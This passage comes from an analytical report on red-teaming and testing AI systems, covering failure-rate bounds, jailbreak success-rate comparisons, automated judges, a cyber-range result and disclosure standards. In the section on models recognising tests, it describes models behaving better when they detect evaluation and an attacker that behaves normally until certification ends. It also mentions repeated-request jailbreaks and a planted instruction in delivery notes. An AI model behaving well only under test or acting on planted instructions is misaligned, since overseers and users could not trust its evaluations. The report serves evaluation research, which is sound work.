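The last assumption is usually false. Some flaws are easy for any team to find, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the chatbot had another 200 flaws that neither team had the skill to find, the figures would still be 40, 30 and 12, and the estimate would still be 100. Littlewood and Strigini described the same effect in software written by separate teams, whose versions fail together on the hardest inputs. The estimate can also be too high if one team concentrates on payments and the other on privacy, because they will share few findings. Red teams with similar training are likely to think alike, so the retailer should normally treat 100 as a minimum.

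A *discovery curve* plots the number of different flaws found against the number of attempts, and it flattens as new flaws become rare. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats software testing as a search for new species, which lets testers use statistical methods that ecologists have developed over decades.

The central estimate depends on how many kinds of failure have appeared exactly once. Suppose the retailer reads 1,000 ordinary conversations, and 20 of them each contain a kind of failure that appears in no other. If the retailer set one conversation aside at random, there would be a 2 per cent chance that it contained a kind of failure missing from the other 999. So the chance that the next conversation will reveal a new kind of failure is also about 2 per cent.

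Testers tend to check the estimated chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure repeatedly, and stop when it looks low enough. This makes an ordinary confidence bound unreliable. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a bound that remains valid however often testers look at it. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure. On average, testers would have to examine 3,045 sessions before they could conclude that the chance was below 10 per cent. When an imperfect automatic judge did most of the checking, the method needed only 896 reliable labels but 8,943 sessions.

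Ten per cent is a modest goal for so much work. The bound also gives every new kind of failure equal weight, whether it misquotes a refund or empties an account. It applies to sessions drawn from the system's expected use, or from a source that differs from that use in known ways. A red team's curve may flatten only because the testers have run out of ideas, and it may climb again when someone with different skills joins.

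Other researchers estimate how often a known kind of failure will occur. A model that normally refuses a prompt may still comply once in many thousands of tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this small probability for each prompt in a test set, then extend the trend in the ten highest values to a larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the most dangerous prompt among 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time. Across all their tests of this kind, they underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases.

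These forecasts are useful for planning, but they assume that future prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers won't adapt. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues also calculated the probability of a particular harmful phrase or keyword rather than judging complete replies.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a way to measure how often a model gives rare harmful replies to a single prompt. Researchers alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful replies more often, sample from the copy and then correct for the alteration. If a reply is 1,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original, it counts as one-thousandth of a reply. This takes far fewer samples than testing the original model directly, but researchers still have to choose which prompt to test.

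### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that the system behaves in the test as it will in use. That assumption is reasonable for a valve but less so for language models, which can often distinguish tests from real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts of both and asked them to identify the tests. If shown one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

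There is some evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a document published with the model, reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some experiments. Recognising the test may also partly explain the newer Claude models' restraint in the UK AI Security Institute's replays of its July 2026 incident.

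Test recognition could greatly weaken the evidence from a clean result. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Only about 300 of 3,000 clean attempts then show how it behaves in use, so the upper bound on its failure rate in use rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. If it recognises every test, the clean run places no limit on that rate. These figures could understate the problem if the scenarios most likely to provoke misbehaviour are also the most obviously artificial. A positive control may not help, because the planted flaw could be in a model that doesn't react to being tested.

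A longer test does not solve this problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves a general version of this claim for an attacker who can interfere with an AI system but waits until it has passed its assessment. Until then, the system produces exactly what an untouched one would, so no statistical test can tell the two apart. In a simulation of cooperating robots, such an attacker caused the robots to receive orders to move too close together in 34 of 36 trials after certification.

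Singh also used a language model as the attacker and gave it only unreliable hints about whether the assessment was over. The attacker estimated the chance that certification had already happened at 7 per cent on average during the assessment and 74 per cent afterwards. With random hints, the figures were 14 and 49 per cent. Singh's attacker is an outsider, but the argument also applies to a model that behaves well only during tests.

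Continuing to monitor the system after certification and permanently withdrawing permission when violations accumulated did reduce violations, from 12 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, even though the attacker could see how the monitoring worked. The system completed fewer tasks, however, because withdrawing permission stops useful work as well.

### What the five views accept, and where they differ

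Supporters of all five views can accept that a red team exercise does not prove a system safe, even if it finds no problems. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a testing standard says that many findings about AI will be only probabilistic and hold for a limited time, and that testers can't evaluate some characteristics rigorously enough to give high assurance. Documenting the procedure makes a result easier to repeat, but the result may still be weak evidence of safety.

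Supporters of the banking model have less to concede, because they use a captured flag to show that an attack can work, not to calculate a failure rate. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* nevertheless recommends adding randomised tests, since AI systems behave less predictably than ordinary software. In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells researchers who find no harm to ask how thoroughly anyone looked, how many patients took part and for how long. Auditors can check that a company has hidden no results, which improves the evidence but doesn't remove its limits. If all five of the retailer's red teams had found nothing, an auditor who obtained every report would have 500 clean attempts instead of 100, and the upper bound on the failure rate would fall from about 3 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

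The concession is most awkward for people who model safety cases on aviation. Littlewood and Strigini summed up the position of DO-178B, the aviation software standard of the time: regulators require a very low failure probability, nobody can prove it, and so "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". They acknowledged that some people called this a caricature. Defenders of the standard have since cited the same mathematics in its favour, arguing that regulators are right not to demand proof that nobody can supply. The good record of airliners supports the defenders, but it comes from decades of flights and gradual changes to proven designs, and a new AI model has no such record.

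People still disagree about whether to use numbers at all. Some safety engineers think that putting a probability on design faults encourages self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone states it, and that stating it as a number lets others challenge it. In AI, CSET doubts that current red teaming of language models can produce any measurable estimate of risk, while Kaur argues that a developer can calculate which claims a test supports. CSET is right about a typical exercise in which experts follow their instincts, but Kaur's approach works when the test uses a large sample of prompts that resembles real use.

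The retailer could sample 3,000 ordinary conversations to estimate an upper limit on how often its chatbot misquotes the refund policy, and use its red team to look for new ways to steal. Neither method could show that the chatbot will never request an unauthorised transfer, so the retailer would still need the payment service to reject any transfer that the customer has not confirmed.

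## Whether results from different exercises can be compared

Suppose the retailer is choosing between two chatbot suppliers. One reports that 1 per cent of attacks on its model succeeded, and the other reports 63 per cent. The two models could be identical, even though the first looks much safer.

The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as having worked. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. In practice, many researchers count goals instead of attempts. If the goal is to get one customer's address, they may try 100 times and record a success if any try works. When each try has a 1 per cent chance of working and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

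1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

When reporting attack success rates, one supplier may count single attempts while another allows 100 tries per goal. Both figures are valid, but the higher one matters more if attackers can keep trying for free.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that make sense to compare and each estimate is accurate. They liken a common mistake in AI research to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

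### Attempts and sampling settings

One of their examples is a 2023 paper in which a new attack on Meta's Llama 2 scored 89 per cent and an established one scored 31 per cent. When testing the new attack, the researchers collected 392 replies to each request and picked the most promising, but they collected only one reply per request when testing the established attack. With 392 tries, a request that works 1 per cent of the time has about a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, so the scores can't show which attack is better.

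The 2023 paper had credited much of the improvement to the model's sampling settings. The best known of these, *temperature*, controls how much the replies vary from one try to the next. Chouldechova and colleagues took 49 replies to each request at each of 49 combinations of settings. When they counted single replies, the success rate stayed at about 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures. When they counted a request as successful if any of its 49 replies worked, the rate rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, some requests that had almost never worked had a small chance of working on each try, and so a large chance of working at least once in 49 tries.

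Repeating a plain request can work almost as well as a sophisticated attack. An earlier study made 160 undisguised requests to a small version of Llama 2, once each, and reported a success rate of 31 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues made each request 50 times at a high temperature and got 83 per cent. The best of the 17 attacks in the earlier study had scored 88 per cent. The two studies did not use identical judges, so the comparison is rough, but anyone who claims that a new attack works should first show that it succeeds more often than making the plain request 50 times.

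The number of tries allowed can also reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests. On one model, an attack that could draw up to 25 replies beat an attack limited to one reply by 32 percentage points. When both could draw up to five, the first attack trailed by 50 points. The researchers had also changed how the first attack searched, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

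Attacks allowed the same number of tries can still differ in effort, because some use far more computing power per try. *Fair ASR* (2026) observes that many evaluations use the same requests and judge for every attack but leave each attack with its original budget. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that one attack can have many variants and recommends reporting how widely their results vary.

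### The judge and the definition of harm

Nguyen and colleagues also scored the attacks with three automated judges. The table shows the results for two of the attacks and the average for all eight, across 150 combinations of request and model.

| Judge | Attack using translation | Attack using a story | Average of eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase | 96.0% | 66.0% | 68.3% |
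| Classifier trained on people's preferences | 62.7% | 0% | 20.0% |
| Language model with written criteria | 2.7% | 37.3% | 26.8% |

Two of the three judges ranked the translation attack first of the eight, and the third ranked it last. The researchers read 50 of one model's final replies to this attack and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, neither refusing it nor helping with it.

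Automated judges can be unreliable when checked against human labels. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 replies that four models had given under attack. The researchers then tested four automated judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time, which is what guessing would achieve. In one comparison, the attack with the highest success rate fell to the lowest once the researchers corrected for the judge's mistakes. That attack can generate thousands of replies to a request, and each one is another chance for the judge to mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

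The judges were tested on hard cases, however, and would probably do better on an ordinary mixture of replies. People labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that judges recognise easily. People agreed that 1,437 of the flagged replies (22 per cent) were harmful, by the paper's counts, although the percentages printed beside those counts appear to be swapped.

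Using the same judge for every system does not make a comparison fair if the judge makes different mistakes on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula:

measured rate = (real successes caught × true rate) + (failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

A judge can be equally accurate on two equally safe chatbots and still make one look safer. Suppose attacks on each chatbot succeed half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80 per cent of the replies from each. On the first, it catches 76 per cent of the successes and wrongly flags 16 per cent of the failures, so the measured success rate is 46 per cent. On the second, it catches 90 per cent and wrongly flags 30 per cent, so the measured rate is 60 per cent, 14 points higher. Similarly, one team testing real models found that its judges often mistook the safe replies of Claude 2.1 for harmful ones, but rarely made that mistake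 with other models.

A judge also needs a definition of harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had its human labellers count a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not have worked. Suppose the retailer's chatbot responds to an attack by inventing a customer's address. The attack succeeded under that rule, but an engineer who checked the address against the customer database would record a failure, because no customer's privacy has suffered.

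The set of requests matters just as much. The study with 160 requests reported that attacks in its "political activities" category succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on two OpenAI models, despite the company's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and concluded that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Several only asked whether the model was able to do something. A high success rate on such requests is not evidence that a model is dangerous. A higher rate in one category than in another also does not show that the model is weaker there, because the requests in that category may be easier to grant.

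### Instructions, testers and pay

The instructions given to testers also affect what they find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and automated methods. Some exercises allowed 30 minutes and others two weeks. The human testers ranged from members of the public to licensed professionals, and organisers offered fixed pay, prizes or just the chance to make AI safer.

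The researchers then ran 22,500 simulated attacks on five models, using the same attacking program and changing only its instructions. Naming a different kind of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, while switching the target model changed them by a factor of about 1.31. Attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4 per cent when they did not. The rate was 15.1 per cent when the instructions included a definition of harm and 18.7 per cent when they did not.

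The effects of examples and definitions are less certain than the effect of the kind of harm, because the five real sets of instructions that the researchers adapted also differed in other ways. A stronger attacking model produced the same main patterns, but no people took part, and human testers may respond to instructions differently.

There is less evidence about human teams. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven experts worked for a total of 144 hours, at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 worked against at least one model. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from often-stereotyped groups had about 45 minutes each. They made 82 attempts, of which 52 succeeded.

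| | Seven experts | 20 people from stereotyped groups |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 144 hours | About 15 hours |
| Attack success rate | 13% | 63% |
| Time per success | 22 minutes | 17 minutes |

The second group looks nearly five times as effective by success rate, but the two groups are close by time per success. Neither measure shows which group was better at red teaming, because they had different tasks and an "attempt" meant different things. In the stereotyping exercise, an attempt averaged nearly seven exchanges with the model. Neither exercise varied its testers' pay or time, so the results can't show what effect more of either would have had.

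The number of people involved can also be misleading. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports inviting 405 people, from beginners to full-time bug hunters, but not all of them took part. There is some evidence from ordinary computer security that it also matters who the testers are. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) found that stable differences between people attacking a network explained about a quarter of the variation in how often they used each type of technique. Replacing one or two members of a four-person team like the retailer's could therefore noticeably change its findings. To measure the effect of pay or experience, an organiser would have to assign testers at random to different conditions and have them all attack the same system.

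### When several institutes test the same model

Government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have tested the same models together to learn how much their methods differ. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B that covered academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages.

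Singapore later led a joint test of two open models in ten languages, with more than 6,000 translated prompts. Both people and a language model judged the replies. The models' safeguards and the automated judge each worked better in some languages than in others, so a poor score in one language could reflect the model, the translation or the judge. In a third exercise, on AI agents, the institutes focused on problems with the methods instead of on the models' scores.

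The network turned some of its experience into guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says that evaluators should always score outputs in the same way, but should choose how to obtain them based on the purpose of the evaluation. As in OpenAI's playbook, a test of what a model can do may need a set-up adapted to that model. The guidance also says that evaluators should check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. But it excludes red teaming, so the network has yet to agree on how to make adversarial tests comparable.

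NIST's draft AI 800-2 is a guide to automated benchmarks, not red teaming, but *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to the draft, quotes its statement that many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST wants evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims beyond the scope of the test.

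This advice would improve most red team reports. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the attack using a story succeeded on 16 of 50 requests to one model, or 32 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 21 to 46 per cent, so a rival attack that scored 40 per cent might be no better. But the interval covers only the chance variation in which requests the researchers used. It does not account for the effect of changing the judge, which could turn 96 per cent into 2.7 per cent.

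### A perfect score and its conditions

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest *cyber range*, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it completed, and an unrelated technical fault ended another, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to break into the range.

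The institute listed many conditions that limit how far readers can conclude that the model can break into any well-defended company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) summarises them.

| Condition | How it changes the meaning of 12 out of 12 |
|---|---|
| The model's safeguards were off | The score describes the model's ability, not what an ordinary customer could make it do |
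| Automatic protection was running, but nobody was watching or responding | The test can't show whether a security team would have stopped the attack |
| A setup error let the models reach protected internal systems | They did not have to break in through the outer machines first |
| One Windows security feature was off because it clashed with the simulation | A company that uses the feature may be harder to attack |
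| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Most companies' networks are very different |
| No person helped, and the models had limited tools and budgets | The models may be capable of more than they showed |

Most of these conditions make the result less alarming, but the last makes it more alarming, and the institute treats the score as a minimum. The National Cyber Security Centre, a British government agency, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It still called the result a significant step up and told organisations to reassess their risks.

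The conditions do much less to undermine the comparison between the models. All three attacked the same flawed range, so the error is unlikely to explain why two always succeeded and the other always failed. Comparisons with other tests are much weaker. In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed the institute's earlier range in three of ten attempts, but that range was a different network. The institute will also correct the setup error in the next version of Zero Energy, so if a future model succeeds in only half its runs there, that would not show that models have become worse at hacking.

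GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent in one evaluation but much lower in another, by Irregular. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges in one set, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. The higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that the labels are a poor guide to how well a model will do. The two evaluators' percentages can't be compared, but both found GPT-6 Astra stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that agreement is useful evidence.

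### A fixed core of tests, or no ranking

Some people conclude that a standard should define a fixed core of tests, with the same requests, number of tries, settings and judge for every system. Public test sets such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench already fix some of these. A core would let the retailer check whether its chatbot had become safer after an update, and would make it harder for suppliers to choose the way of counting that makes their results look best.

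Chouldechova and colleagues argue that standardising the set-up is not enough, because the judge may still make different mistakes on different systems. They recommend measuring and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and each type of attack. That is practical for a small core, since people could check a sample of replies from every system. Choosing only requests that are easy to judge would also reduce errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* raised its judges' average accuracy to 70 per cent this way, but such a test could miss subtle harms such as propaganda.

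Developers could also train their models to resist the attacks published in a core set of tests without making them safer against others. Keeping the tests secret would help, though perhaps not always. When Dave and colleagues simulated a market for AI models, hiding the test items narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. They present this as a hypothesis to investigate because simulated companies may not behave like real ones.

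The opposing conclusion is that nobody should rank systems by red team results at all. Testers who follow promising leads will test two systems differently, and even the regulators' tests of banks have no pass mark. If a skilled team finds nine flaws in one chatbot and a hurried team finds two in another, the difference reflects the teams more than the chatbots.

That is a good reason not to rank systems by open-ended searches, but buyers still have to choose between products. If no common test exists, they will compare whatever numbers the suppliers publish. The better policy is to compare products on a small core of common tests and leave the search for new flaws unranked. Even the ranking from those tests is trustworthy only if it stays the same when the judge or the number of tries changes.

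The retailer could ask both suppliers for their success rates after one, ten and 100 tries on the same requests, then have its staff read 100 of each model's replies. Whichever model it bought, it could use both suppliers' red team findings as a list of attacks to try on its own chatbot.

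## What red team reports disclose, and to whom

The retailer can try its suppliers' red team findings on its own chatbot only if the suppliers share the exact text of the attacks, which would also help a thief. A customer deciding whether to trust the chatbot with her address needs much less detail. Anyone who reports a red team exercise therefore has to decide what to write down and who may read each part.

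### Six early exercises

In 2024 Feffer and colleagues examined what the public could learn about six red team exercises. Five tested company models: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The sixth was the public event at DEF CON.

Specific examples of harmful output were public for only three of the six. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from one exercise so that others could use them to test their own models, and OpenAI and DeepMind published some examples. Anthropic published none from its national security work because it did not yet have a safe way to tell the people affected.

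Organisers who hired members of the public usually disclosed some costs, such as hourly pay. Those who used experts or automated attackers did not, and no organiser published the full cost. Feffer and colleagues consider costs fairly safe to publish, and outside groups need this information to judge whether they could afford a similar exercise. Companies also often gave no details of their fixes, so readers could not tell whether the problems remained.

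Feffer and colleagues responded with a question bank covering three phases. Before the exercise, organisers record which version of the model they will test, what safeguards it has, which weakness they are looking for and why they chose it. They also set a threshold of acceptable risk and decide how to judge whether the exercise succeeded.

During the exercise, the organizers record the red team's expertise and likely blind spots, its incentives, its instructions and its access to the model. They also record the time, computing power and automated tools available, and whether these match what a real attacker would have. Afterwards, they report the resources used, how well the exercise met its criteria, which fixes they propose, who will make them and how someone will check that they work. They also state who will see the report and when, and justify withholding or delaying any details.

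Two years later, Feffer and colleagues found that organisers still differed in how they reported one of these items, the instructions. Across the 228 exercises and methods in their 2026 review, some researchers published the instructions in full, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and some mentioned red teaming without describing the instructions. The instructions in one exercise were to "make the AI behave badly", while some for automated attackers ran to more than 500 words. Because instructions affected success rates in their simulations, Feffer and colleagues consider results uninterpretable without them. At a minimum, they want organisers to describe the instructions' main features, such as their length, any examples and any definition of harm, which organisers could do without publishing the text.

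### What a report should contain

*Audit Cards* (2025) found that most AI regulations and frameworks gave little guidance on rigorous reporting. Several groups have since tried to provide such guidance, though mostly for tests other than red teaming.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It draws on advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. On one criterion, a report earns half a point if it states whether a score is strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. It earns the full point if it also gives the range of scores that would count as such evidence and states whether the developer chose that range before the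 test. In one of the paper's sample answers, the developer decided beforehand that a score below 60 per cent, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level laboratory skill.

The standard by McCaslin and colleagues requires all the information to be in one document, so that readers don't have to search for it. A developer may leave out dangerous details if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and publishes that party's statement about them. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet the standard even if the test was badly flawed, which is also true of CONSORT in medicine. They also warn that the standard's first version is not sufficient for red teaming. For example, none of its criteria covers what human attackers were told to do or how they changed course.

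The guidance NAAIMES issued in July 2026 excludes red teaming too, but two of its requests would suit a red team report. NAAIMES asks evaluators to state which aspects of the subject they left out and, if they improve their method as they go, to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Red teamers change their method constantly, so their record would be long, but readers could use it to tell planned attacks from improvised ones.

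The Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote more general advice for the same network, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The advice, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, is that evaluators should explain their purpose, methods and conflicts of interest, the system's version and settings, and the limits of the results. They should also report a confidence interval with almost every score.

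Of these bodies, only the Japan AI Safety Institute gives guidance specifically about red team reports. It says the attackers' report should include the date, the starting conditions, the routes into the system and a list of scenarios. For each successful attack, the report should give its purpose, the exact input and reply, and why it counted as a success. It should also state whether the system's operators noticed. The table below leaves out Part 7 of ISO/IEC TS 42119, which is unfinished.

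The table combines these requests and adds what team A might write about the leaked address. "Question bank" means the 2024 work by Feffer and colleagues. "Canada" and "Japan" mean the two institutes' guidance.

| What the report should contain | Guidance that asks for it includes | What team A might write |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and threat model | Question bank, STREAM, NAAIMES, Canada | Could a fraudster get other customers' data or refunds? |
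| System version and safeguards | Question bank, STREAM, Canada | The June version with filters on, connected to a copy of the accounts |
| What nobody tested | Question bank, NAAIMES | The help desk, and attacks in languages other than English |
| Testers and conflicts of interest | Question bank, Canada | Four security specialists, paid by the retailer |
| Instructions, access and time | Question bank | Source code and chat window, for up to two weeks |
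| Number of attempts and uncertainty | STREAM, Canada | The attack worked in 3 of 50 repeats |
| Rule for judging success, and checks on the judge | STREAM, NAAIMES, Canada, Japan | The reply matched an address in the database |
| An example | STREAM, Japan | Exact text for the engineers, a redacted version for others |
| A comparison | Question bank, STREAM, NAAIMES | No leaks in 50 orders without the planted instruction |
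| Changes of method | NAAIMES | We added delivery notes on the sixth day |
| What result would have changed the conclusion | STREAM | We would have reported no critical flaw if no address had leaked |
| Whether anyone noticed the attack | Japan | Unknown, because nobody was monitoring the copy |
| Repairs, and who will make them | Question bank, Japan | The chatbot team will change how it reads notes, and we will repeat the attack |
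| Disagreements about the result | STREAM | One tester thought the flaw less serious because it needs a customer account |
| Reasons for withholding anything | Question bank | The exact text stays private until the repair works |

Most of these entries need only one sentence. The number of attempts and the changes of method are the hardest to supply afterwards, so testers have to record them as they work.

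### What companies publish

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and eight of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any benchmark, and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most five of 19. The companies published their reports before STREAM existed, and all three scorers had helped write it.

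Every report failed to meet the same seven criteria. For example, none included sample questions from the benchmarks or stated concretely what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion about its model.

Missing context can make a true figure misleading. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59 per cent on a virology test, which suggested no progress. It disclosed that it had used a version in which the model chose one answer to each question, but did not warn that this format might hide a difference between the models. When the test's makers later used a harder version, in which the model had to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

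*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, covering about 102,000 benchmark results for 5,816 models. At least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt format, was missing for 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure checked. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same thing, the outsiders gave 16.6 per cent of these details and the developers gave none. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark. This matters because, when several organisations did report the same measure, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5 per cent threshold about half the time. The survey drew on existing databases, though, so a company's own paper may contain some of the missing details.

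These two studies cover benchmarks, which are easier to document than red teaming because the questions don't change during the test. System cards from 2026 contain some of the items in the table, and their publishers have revised the cards after release. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and six days later clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training, adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes these as two configurations of one model with different safeguards, so readers need to check which configuration each test used. Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair in June and two days later corrected several figures that had named the wrong model.

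Shorter documents give readers less to check. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's refusal to help with hacking), compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is useful, but a buyer would also want to know how many requests there were, how many tries were allowed for each and how accurate the judge was. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as safer than its predecessor on difficult requests from real use and human red teaming, but gives no figure and refers readers to the full card.

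Outside reviewers have also criticised the full cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded that the June card overstated how far others could verify its contents and understated how serious some declines in safety were. The reviewers found similar limitations in cards from OpenAI and Google, but rated Anthropic's better on comparisons with competitors and on whether test questions had leaked into the training data. Michael Riegler, who led this review, also co-wrote *Evaluation Cards*, so the two criticisms are not fully independent.

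Companies that do good testing do not always report on it well. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited OpenAI with strong external testing, but Simula's reviewers found its documentation lacking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored companies' promises, gave one company 21 per cent for its commitments to be open about test results, partly because its promised model cards would cover only public benchmarks. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which covers much more than safety tests, gave 13 companies an average score of 41 out of 100 in 2025, 17 points lower than the year before. The drop may overstate how much more secretive companies became, because Stanford had made several indicators stricter.

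The largest disclosure gap may be in products built on models. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four agents in an index of AI agents had their own system cards. Of the 13 most autonomous agents, only four came with any published safety evaluation of the agent itself. If a retailer gave a chatbot access to customers' accounts, customers could not learn from the supplier's system card for the underlying model whether the chatbot was safe. The retailer would have to publish that information itself.

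Asking for more detail also makes reports longer. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by a regular reader of system cards, has a section headed "Another Week Another Giant System Card" and passes quickly over parts that had changed little since earlier cards. A standard order of contents would make items easier to find, and a list of changes would show regular readers what was new.

### Different reports for different readers

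The Canadian institute distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers or owners who have to fix the system. Business customers and rival developers do not fit neatly into these groups. The retailer, for example, needs to know more about its supplier's model than the public does, but cannot repair it. The table shows what each reader might receive about the leaked address.

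| Reader | Decision to make | Information about the leak |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer's customers | Whether to use the chatbot | Testers exposed an address in a trial, and the retailer has fixed the flaw |
| The supplier of the model | How to repair it | Exact attack text, logs and settings |
| Other businesses using the model | Whether to restrict their own chatbots | Affected versions, type of attack and a temporary precaution |
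| A regulator | Whether the retailer acted responsibly | Full report, including failed attacks and the repair plan |
| Developers of other models | Whether they have the same weakness | Enough detail to test for it, once the supplier has had time to act |

Bank regulators already divide the information this way. They read the full test reports and pass on only attestations and anonymized lessons. This secrecy is easier to justify because the regulators can follow up on the repairs. An AI developer that kept its red team reports private would lack that justification if no comparable regulator read them.

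*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers whether evaluators working inside a company might publish nothing, a summary or detailed continuing reports. A summary would cover the scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations, but not the detailed evidence. The evaluators' agreement with the company could also let it block the findings but still require publication of the assessment's purpose and dates. If the company blocked the findings, readers would still know that something was missing, which they would not know if the company could also redact the assessment's existence.

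Lee (2024), in *No Safety Without Standards*, proposed sending red team results to a central body, with detailed logs of what the company did to fix the problems. That body would compare reports from different companies and disclose threats to the public if necessary. She also suggested a tiered system, modelled on incident reporting in other industries, with mandatory reporting for organisations and voluntary reporting for members of the public.

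### How aviation shares near misses

Aviation has an incident-reporting system partly because one airline did not learn from another's near miss. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to Washington and narrowly avoided hitting a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. About six weeks later, on December 1, a TWA airliner descended too early on the same approach and hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Something similar happened in AI when Google repeated the training-data flaw that OpenAI had already fixed.

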